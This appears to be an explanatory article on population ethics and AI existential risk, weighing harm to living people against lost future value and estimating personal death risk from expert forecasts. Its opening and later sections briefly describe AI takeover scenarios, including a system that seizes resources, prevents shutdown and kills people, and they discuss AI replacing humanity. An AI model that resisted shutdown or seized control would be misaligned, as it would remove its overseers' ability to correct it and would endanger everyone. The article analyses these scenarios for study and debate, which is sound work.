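# Defining AI catastrophe by harm to people alive today or by lost future value

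## Two ways to count what an AI catastrophe would destroy

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by artificial intelligence, whether the system acts by itself or people use it as a weapon. In the worst case, everyone dies. In most accounts of how that could happen, developers build a system that is better than any human at science, planning and persuasion, but fail to give it the goals they intended. The system gains control of money, computers and factories, prevents people from switching it off, and kills them, either because they might interfere or because it uses the land and energy they need for something else. In other accounts, a person deliberately uses an AI to kill, for example by having it design a virus.

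How likely this is remains in dispute. People who agree that it would be terrible can also disagree about why, and there are two common ways to count the loss. The *present-lives measure* includes only what a catastrophe does to people who exist now, about eight billion people who would each lose the rest of their life. The *lost-future measure* is based mainly on the value of the future lives and achievements that a catastrophe prevents. It also includes the eight billion deaths, but they make up a small part of the total because the people who could live later might outnumber those alive today many times over.

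The choice of measure often makes little difference. Killing everyone, for example, is a disaster by either one. The two measures differ on how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. The standard example of this difference comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Few people are likely to dispute that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99% dead, and later surveys with a similar question found that they do, as Schubert reports in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Parfit himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very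 much greater".

The puzzle is the same if an AI catastrophe replaces the war. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion. One that kills everyone kills another 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. On the present-lives measure, every death counts equally, so the difference between no catastrophe and 99% dead is 99 times as large as the difference between 99% and 100% dead.

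Parfit argues for the other answer by noting that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war could have children, rebuild and continue that history. Killing them as well would end it, so on the lost-future measure their deaths would account for almost all of the loss.

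This assumes that the survivors recover. If the 80 million and their descendants instead lived by subsistence farming forever and never rebuilt a technological civilisation, most of the future would already be lost once 99% of people were dead, and killing the last 1% would add much less to the loss. *Extinction* here means the death of all humans, with no later recovery. *Near-extinction* means a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Parfit's claim is about how much worse the first is than the second.

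Parfit thought that both classical utilitarians and people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could find that distance so great. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, and extinction removes a vast amount of it. The others would agree if they care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. For them the loss lies in the highest achievements, which would come in later centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for secular ethics, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Both groups need to believe that the future would be good. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that views giving strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction is bad, and that some people would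 welcome it for the sake of other animals.

### Person-affecting and impersonal views

The choice between the two measures involves an argument about people who never come to exist. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Lucia and Leo, who never meet. If they had, they would have had a daughter, Linda, who would have lived a happy life. The question is whether the world is worse without Linda.

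On an *impersonal view*, it is worse, other things being equal, if Linda never exists, because the absence of a good life is a loss even though nobody exists to suffer it. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and if Linda never exists, there is nobody for it to be worse for. The two views disagree about extinction for the same reason, since extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

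Extinction as people usually imagine it includes billions of violent deaths, which everyone counts as bad, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of future people is also bad. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, removes those violent deaths with a thought experiment. Suppose people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only if they have no children, and everyone chooses to do so. Human history ends when the last of them dies, though nobody has died early and everybody got what they wanted. If this outcome is still bad, the reason must involve the people who never lived.

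Parfit believed that a world without descendants would very likely be much worse than a world with them. This conflicts with what he called the Narrow Telic Principle, the claim that one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. He thought the principle deeply mistaken but conceded that it isn't obviously so, since we may well doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for nobody.

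His main objection concerns a woman called Clare. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty, after a life well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the child who dies at forty has no complaint, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. This is the *non-identity problem*, and it also arises for whole societies. A policy of cheap energy might cause floods and heat waves that kill people centuries from now. But the policy also changes countless details of daily life, including who meets whom and when they conceive, so those victims would never have existed without it. The narrow principle therefore implies that the policy makes nothing worse.

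Some philosophers accept that result. Others hold that we have reasons to avoid such effects, but weaker ones than if the effects were worse for particular people. The objection proves less about extinction than it might seem to, though, because Clare has a child either way. One can believe that she should wait, because it is better that the people who exist have longer lives, and still deny that it is better for more people to exist. Someone who advises Clare to wait could therefore see nothing wrong with the childless thousand-year world. Parfit himself separated the two questions and thought the one about numbers was much harder.

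"Person-affecting" views differ over whose interests they count. The narrowest is the present-lives measure, which counts only people who exist now. Suppose a woman is eight months pregnant today. Her child will almost certainly exist whatever a government decides about AI this week, and a catastrophe thirty years from now would kill that child. The present-lives measure omits this death (on the usual assumption that a fetus is not yet a person), but a view that counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose includes it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), an early and much-cited paper on the value of the far future, describes a version that also includes it, because our obligations run to people who exist and to people who will come to exist, and when a person is born doesn't matter in itself.

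In practice the wider views often end up close to the narrow one, for the reason the energy policy illustrates. Almost any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm meets which egg, so hardly anyone born much later would exist whichever option was chosen. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote, with an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs. Shulman (2019), in *Person-affecting views may be dominated*, reports that the philosopher Michael Plant concludes from it that altruists should attend to short-run effects on long-lived creatures already here, which includes humans and dogs but not chickens or ants. But the wider views are not always so close to the narrow one, so rejecting the present-lives measure does not mean rejecting every person-affecting view. Greaves finds it unclear what a person-affecting approach implies about the badness of extinction. Parfit ended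 up defending a "wide" person-affecting principle to solve Clare's case, while still holding that a future without people would be very much worse.

Using the present-lives measure also doesn't commit anyone to a person-affecting view. An impersonal theorist can use it as a lower bound on the loss. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley says it is widely agreed that the interests of existing people give some reason to reduce the risk of extinction. Many impersonal views keep that reason and add another, the prospect of happy future generations.

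### What "existential" refers to

Bostrom's paper compares the two ways of counting. If what matters is the total number of good lives, he argues, the overriding aim should be to reduce existential risk, by which he means the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then considers the harm to existing people. Sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from the lives of each of the roughly six billion people then alive, or about 240 billion years in all. Bostrom considers this an enormous disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, preventing extinction is very important on this view, but not the dominant concern. Greaves cites a 2013 paper by Bostrom for the argument that even a tiny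 reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could be worth a great deal.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An *existential catastrophe* is the destruction of that potential. Extinction is the plainest example, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

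An AI-enabled dictatorship that killed hardly anyone would meet the definition if it lasted forever and left people with lives of little value, but a new dark age that lasted for centuries and then lifted would not, however many people died in it. Ord doesn't mean to exclude the potential of successors to *Homo sapiens* from the definition. Greaves adds that if intelligent, sentient AIs replaced humanity and lived well in large numbers, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If the AIs had killed the people they replaced, it would still be a catastrophe on the present-lives measure.

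The word "permanent" also causes difficulty, because shortly after a world dictatorship took power, nobody could know that it would last, so nobody could be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Greaves therefore leans towards defining existential catastrophe by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large part of the value we could reasonably have expected from the future, even if luck later restores it.

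None of these definitions specifies when a catastrophe must happen. A system that kills everyone five years from now would destroy humanity's long-term potential, as would one that does so in five hundred years. A danger can therefore be both near-term and existential, and people who work on AI risk generally have such a danger in mind.

### Alexander's distinction

Ordinary usage has drifted from the definition, partly because "existential" sounds so much like "extinction". An example is *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, an April 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Alexander (2022) complained that the movement was presenting AI safety as a cause for people who care about the far future. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative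 AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If the forecast was right, a reader under about fifty might die because of AI, along with everyone they knew, so Alexander saw little reason to begin with descendants in the year 30,000. He preferred to speak of "existential risk" with non-philosophers, partly because he thought it would persuade more of them.

Alexander did allow that the two outlooks can conflict, and gave a hypothetical example. You can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted in expectation. Someone counting only the living might be indifferent, but someone counting future generations would choose to prevent the war without hesitation. Alexander doubted that real choices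 often look like this.

William MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with the word "longtermism", distinguished two claims when replying to Alexander. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future, for the sake of the people who will live in it, is a key moral priority. *Strong longtermism* is the view that this is the overriding one. MacAskill preferred to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident of it.

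Another reply is that Alexander's contrast conflates when a danger arrives with why it matters. "Existential risk", like "longtermism", refers to the long-term future by definition, and a longtermist has good reason to worry about a machine that might kill everyone in 2031. Someone who wants to warn an audience that AI may kill them soon should avoid both terms and speak of an imminent risk of human extinction.

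This seems right as a point about words, and it doesn't affect Alexander's main point that a danger near enough and likely enough gives living people a reason to act, whatever they believe about the unborn. But the reason for fearing a danger still depends partly on its date. A catastrophe in the year 2200 would kill almost nobody alive today, so it counts for very little on the present-lives measure, but on the lost-future measure it is nearly as bad as the same catastrophe next year. Unlike Parfit's argument, Alexander's therefore depends on dates close to Cotra's.

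## The argument from lost future value

The longtermist argument needs no forecast of when AI will become dangerous. It has four premises:

1. The future could contain a very large number of people.
2. On balance, their lives would be good.
3. More good lives make the world better.
4. If humanity goes extinct, none of those people will ever live.

Together they imply that extinction would destroy far more value than the deaths of everyone now alive. To turn this into a recommendation, longtermists add that people can make extinction less likely today. Even a tiny reduction in its probability can seem worth a great deal, because it is multiplied by the enormous value that extinction would destroy.

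### Counting future lives

Bostrom gives one such number in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 paper that Greaves cites. He adopts Parfit's assumption that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, and assumes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. A billion people at a time for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life. If a life lasts about a hundred years, that is 10^16 lives, or more than a million for every person alive today.

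Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, say from 10% to 9.999999%. As a fraction, this reduction is 10^-8. Multiplying it by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, so the project is worth as much in expectation as saving 100 million people. On the present-lives measure, the same project saves 80 people in expectation, which is 10^-8 of eight billion.

Bostrom considers 10^16 conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists scenarios with 10^14 to 10^45 future lives. The lowest figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as mammal species often do, with ten billion lives per century. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that even this comes to roughly 10,000 future people for every person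 alive. The highest figure assumes digital minds spread across the Milky Way.

Doubts about the large scenarios reduce the expected number of future people less than one might expect. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32. Greaves and MacAskill therefore use 10^24 as their main estimate. But they understand why someone would distrust an argument that relies on tiny probabilities of science-fiction scenarios, so they also run their calculations with 10^14.

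### Safety before speed

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. Delaying colonization by a century would then lose roughly 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion per second. With simulated minds, the loss is about 10^29 lives per second. A utilitarian might at first conclude from these figures that nothing matters more than developing technology faster.

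Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-year delay wastes about a billionth of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth developing AI a century later if this lowered the risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

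The ranking depends on counting people who don't exist yet. People alive today will die of old age if the technology that could save them comes too late, so Bostrom thinks someone concerned only with them has to weigh speed against safety.

### From value to spending

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate chooses. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting about a hundred years from now), and does much more good then than in the near future.

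Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the risk by one in 100,000. With only 10^14 future lives at stake, the spending would save an expected one billion lives, or 100 per $100, 4,000 times as many as bednets.

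Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance, they calculate that AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100 and bednets would be better. They consider such numbers unreasonable. The 0.1% risk looks cautious, but the effect of the billion dollars is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. They make similar calculations for further work on detecting asteroids and for preparing against pandemics. With 10^14 future lives, the cautious estimate, both save fewer lives per $100 than bednets do. Only AI safety still saves more, and its effect is the hardest of the three to measure.

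A more general objection is that people may be unable to influence the distant future. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) collects cases in which large effects faded within decades. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. But extinction is permanent, because it leaves nobody to rebuild. Thorstad accepts that a programme to find dangerous asteroids may have been justified by its long-run effects. The objection is stronger against projects that try to steer a civilisation that will survive anyway.

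### Whether the lives would be good

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and he considers this a modest assumption. Most people think that typical lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide lives at least as good. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may disagree, and some of them would see no loss in extinction, however many lives it prevented.

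A pessimist of this kind can still have a longtermist reason to work on AI. Greaves and MacAskill describe a superintelligent system that takes over and fills the galaxy with other AIs, and a dictator who uses such a system to rule forever. Vast numbers of sentient beings might live under either regime. Making their lives less bad would matter even if it would be better for nobody to live.

The premise that more good lives are better also depends on counting a life equally whenever it is lived. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that a person's well-being is no less valuable because they were born in 2960 instead of 1960. If we discounted well-being by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but report that almost all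 moral philosophers reject one. Beard and Kaczmarek, by contrast, argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that moral concern should decline over time, partly because of special duties and equality.

### Whether preventing a life is a loss

People with person-affecting views reject the premise that more good lives make the world better. Elliott Thornley's *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) traces the usual defence to two claims. The first is that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of well-being to compare. If both are true, adding a happy person to the world doesn't make it better.

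But the same two claims imply that it isn't bad to create someone whose life is nothing but misery. Such a life would be no worse for that person than never existing, and it need not be worse for anyone else. Hardly anyone accepts this. One could say instead that existence can be worse than non-existence but never better, though one then has to explain the difference.

Thornley takes another objection from the philosopher Tomi Francis. Suppose a hundred people exist, each with a well-being of 40, and there are three options:

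| | The hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because everyone who already exists gains and the extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, because a hundred people each lose one point while ten billion each gain 59. It follows that C is better than A. C differs from A only in having ten billion extra happy people, so adding happy people can make the world better.

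A defender can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable. If C is possible, B wrongs the ten billion by leaving them at 41 when they could have had 100. Thornley finds this unconvincing, because in B they live as well as everyone else. It is also an odd reason to choose A, because they would never exist in A.

Some defenders therefore give up the claim about value and argue only that we are permitted, but not required, to create happy people. They must then decide how to handle the non-identity problem. Suppose you can create either Amy, whose life would be barely worth living (welfare 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). *Narrow* views permit either choice, while *wide* views require you to create Bobby.

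Wide views face a difficulty when pulling one lever creates Amy and pulling another prevents Bobby from being created. If you decide about each lever separately, a wide view can allow you to pull both, since you need not create anyone. If the levers are tied together, so that you must pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong, even though the result is the same. A wide view could avoid this by forbidding you to pull both levers in either case, but then whether you may decline to create Bobby today depends on whether you created Amy years ago.

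Narrow views have trouble when a third option is added, creating both Amy and Bobby at 10. Creating Amy alone at 1 then looks wrong, because she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. Creating both also looks wrong, because Bobby could have had 100. But if you must therefore create only Bobby, adding an option you shouldn't take has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

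These cases show how hard it is to build a tidy person-affecting theory, but they don't settle the matter. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* acknowledges that a growing number of philosophers accept that one may create the person with the barely good life. Meacham has built a person-affecting theory meant to solve the non-identity problem and Parfit's other puzzles. Someone who feels sure that never being born harms nobody may find the odd verdicts of person-affecting views easier to accept than a duty to fill the galaxy with people.

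Person-affecting views can still support work on AI safety if they count everyone who will exist whatever we do. If an AI dictatorship and a free society would both last for a million years, the choice between them affects how well a vast population lives but may hardly change its size. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think their case for AI safety depends much less on population ethics than the case for preventing extinction does. This argument doesn't persuade everyone, because the two societies would contain different individuals. A strict narrow view provides no way to compare them, whereas a wide view matches up the two populations and compares how well they live.

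### Whether AI would end the future or inherit it

An asteroid that kills everyone leaves no humans to settle the galaxy. Another intelligent species might evolve in the time the Earth has left, but Bostrom considers this far from certain, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes. Even if one did evolve, it might not value what we value.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a takeover by AI is different, because machines capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. If the machines can live well, as Greaves allows, human extinction need not prevent good lives in the future.

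One objection is that AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them could be worth nothing. Barnett thinks this assumes without justification that only biological brains can produce moral value. A commenter, Denkenberger, replied to Barnett that the argument works only if an AI future would be almost exactly as good as a human one, because so much is at stake that a difference of one part in a billion would outweigh everyone alive.

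Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only delay the loss of human control. The benefit would then be some extra centuries of human rule, which is very little on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that this argument requires near-certainty that humans will eventually lose control. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that humans keep control for good, and they would use the future much better than AIs would, the stakes remain astronomical.

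Denkenberger's arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that a lot is at stake. Someone who thinks AIs would live better than we do could use it to argue for a takeover. Another commenter noted that Barnett's argument doesn't cover every AI catastrophe. If people used AI to design a virus that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, the power stations would fail and nothing would replace us.

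### How long humanity would have to last

Humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. Many longtermists also believe that the risk of extinction is high, and Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that believing the risk is high is hard to reconcile with expecting such a long future. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years.

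Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works through a simple model that Ord also uses. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

*V* is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20%, but 999 times that value if the risk is 0.1%.

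Suppose someone now cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing any later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets *v* for this century and can expect *V* from the centuries that follow. Together these are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

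Halving a 20% risk of extinction is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Halving the larger risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

In the earlier example, with eight billion people living for a century each and a constant risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth 40 billion lives. Lowering the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth 400 lives. This is far fewer than Bostrom's 100 million and only five times the 80 lives on the present-lives measure.

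More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but they raise it least when the risk is high. Suppose each century is more valuable than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries if it is 0.2%. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth also adds little when the risk is high. At 20%, with no growth in value, it is worth about five-ninths of a century.

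The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a short dangerous period because it has acquired powerful technology before learning to manage it. If it survives, it will be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth, with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period:

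| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the danger has to end soon, and the risk per century after that has to be very low, around one in ten million, to expect anything like Bostrom's billion years. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall that far too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but doesn't explain how this would reduce the risk by that much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the dangers of AI and engineered viruses come from new technology. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety that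 benefits everyone.

AI itself might end the dangerous period. A superintelligent system with good goals could guard against every later threat, so humanity would be safe once it had survived the arrival of AI. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside. It is probably the most natural form of the reply for people who worry mainly about AI, but it requires the system to start out safe and then keep its goals and power for millions of years. A power that nobody could challenge might also turn into the inescapable dystopia that Ord fears.

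### Whether living people become negligible

Even if the time of perils hypothesis is true and the enormous numbers are right, Barnett would object to what follows from them. On Bostrom's reasoning, even a minuscule reduction in the probability of extinction is worth more than saving billions of lives. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a policy that led to the deaths of a billion living people would be justified if it lowered the risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Barnett thinks we should be very reluctant to impose massive, concrete harms on people alive today for speculative benefits that may take billions of years to arrive. He would, however, accept a short delay to AI if it reduced the risk enough.

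Bostrom's 2013 paper comes close to the conclusion Barnett rejects. It suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. It adds that saving those lives would have a direct benefit, but would almost certainly matter more through its side effects on existential risk.

The best reply starts with Greaves and MacAskill's statement that their thesis, strong longtermism, is only comparative. They think the benefits available in the far future are many times larger than those available in the near future, but they don't think the near-future benefits are small in absolute terms. Similarly, a doctor who saves a hundred patients instead of one need not think the one patient's life is worth little.

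This answers the charge that longtermists place a low value on living people, but the one patient still dies. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* describes the practical worry that if the far future outweighs the present in every comparison, money will gradually move away from people in need today, particularly in poor countries. A related complaint is that longtermism requires more of voters than they would accept.

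Greaves and MacAskill have a stronger answer to Barnett's example. They base their case on far-future benefits that people can obtain without net harm in the near future. They compare ways to spend money that would otherwise be wasted, which is very different from a policy that kills a billion people. Bostrom also calls prioritising existential risk a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. A longtermist can therefore fund AI safety before bednets and still refuse to sacrifice living people for a slightly better chance of a long future. But the refusal has to come from a separate moral principle, such as a rule against causing great harm, because the sum of expected lives would favour the sacrifice.

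## AI catastrophe as a risk of death for people now alive

The common-sense argument for worrying about AI needs no estimate of how many people could live in the future, and no view about whether it would be good for them to exist. It treats an AI catastrophe as one more thing that could kill you, like cancer or a car accident. Three numbers determine how large the risk is:

personal risk = chance of a catastrophe in the period × share of people it kills × chance of being alive when it happens

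Suppose there is a 4% chance that a catastrophe kills half of all people in the next twenty years. Someone with a 90% chance of being alive when it happens then has a 4% × 50% × 90% = 1.8% chance of dying in it. This assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely to kill anyone, wherever they live.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate this risk for Americans over the next decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider three causes, using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

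1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because 1 − (1 − 0.0185)^10 ≈ 17%.
3. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so five billion deaths would be at least 5/9 of everyone. Each person's risk is then at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
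4. About 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of something else during the decade. Multiplying 1.03% by the remaining 93.55% gives 0.96%, or about 1%.

Shulman and Thornley describe this as about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They cite roughly 41,000 road deaths a year, or 0.12% of the population over a decade, which makes the ratio closer to eight. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, which would make it almost nine. Such comparisons predate the recent progress in AI. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) reported a claim that an American was more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

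Ord's estimate of 10% per century for AI alone is equivalent to 1.05% per decade. Multiplying by 5/9 gives 0.58%, and allowing for other causes of death gives about 0.55%, or one in 180. This is still about five times the risk from cars at the 2025 rate. On the present-lives measure, a 1.05% chance of five billion deaths is more than 50 million expected deaths over the decade.

### Forecasts since Ord

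Ord published his estimate in 2020. More recent forecasts often have earlier dates, but they concern different events, so any comparison should account for who was asked and about what.

The most useful estimates for this purpose come from a May and June 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered two scenarios for AI in 2030: slow progress, in which it is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

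Some researchers give much higher figures for extinction itself. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and gave his own estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table also includes results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

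| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes extinction, no date | 10–20% |
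| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The panel's forecast covers deaths and gives dates, but it does not distinguish between a catastrophe that kills 11% of people and one that kills everyone. The four named researchers are people whose views made news, not a sample of any larger group. Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes.

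Some other figures are even less suitable as estimates of this risk. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. But the study covers harms such as fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons, so its figures aren't estimates of the chance of mass death. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question. Their answers are weak evidence because the models learned from text by people already debating the question.

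### Comparison with ordinary mortality

How much AI adds to a person's risk of death depends heavily on age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying within a year as about one in 1,400 at age 20, one in 260 at 50 and one in 22 at 80. The next table uses these figures to compare ten-year risks, assuming that a catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the decade. For the expert panel, it assumes that the risk rises steadily between 2030 and 2050. The lower end of each range is for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, and the upper end is for one that kills everyone.

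| Chance of dying within ten years | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary causes | 0.9% | 5.5% | 56% |
| AI, Ord's 10% per century, 5/9 killed | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| AI, expert panel, slow progress | 0.04–0.4% | 0.03–0.3% | 0.03–0.3% |
| AI, expert panel, rapid progress | 0.2–2.2% | 0.2–2.1% | 0.2–1.6% |
| AI, Hubinger, everyone killed | at least 10% | at least 9.8% | at least 7.3% |

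Because 20-year-olds have a low risk of dying from other causes, even Ord's older estimate raises their total risk by more than half. For a 20-year-old woman, whose risk from ordinary causes is 0.5%, it more than doubles the total. If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI is more than ten times as likely as all other causes combined to kill a 20-year-old, and almost twice as likely to kill a 50-year-old. An 80-year-old would still be far more likely to die of an ordinary cause. Young people would also lose more years of life, about 60 on average at age 20 compared with nine at age 80.

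Such ratios can mislead unless they are read alongside the absolute risk. A commenter on *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, noticed that its calculation had left out the third number in the formula, so it counted some people as killed by AI in years when they would already have died of something else. Correcting this made only a small difference. The commenter's more important objection was that dying young is unlikely even on the post's assumptions. People who do die young tend to die of things that kill young people, such as being hit by a bus, so it means little that AI comes first on that list. A 0.58% chance of being killed by AI in the next ten years is large compared with the other dangers facing a 20-year-old, but it still leaves a 99.4% chance that AI won't kill them in that time.

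### What the argument requires

The argument works only if catastrophe has a significant chance of happening within the lifetimes of people now alive. In Bostrom's example, a safety project worth 100 million lives on the lost-future measure lowers each living person's risk by only one in 100 million, which is too little for anyone to notice.

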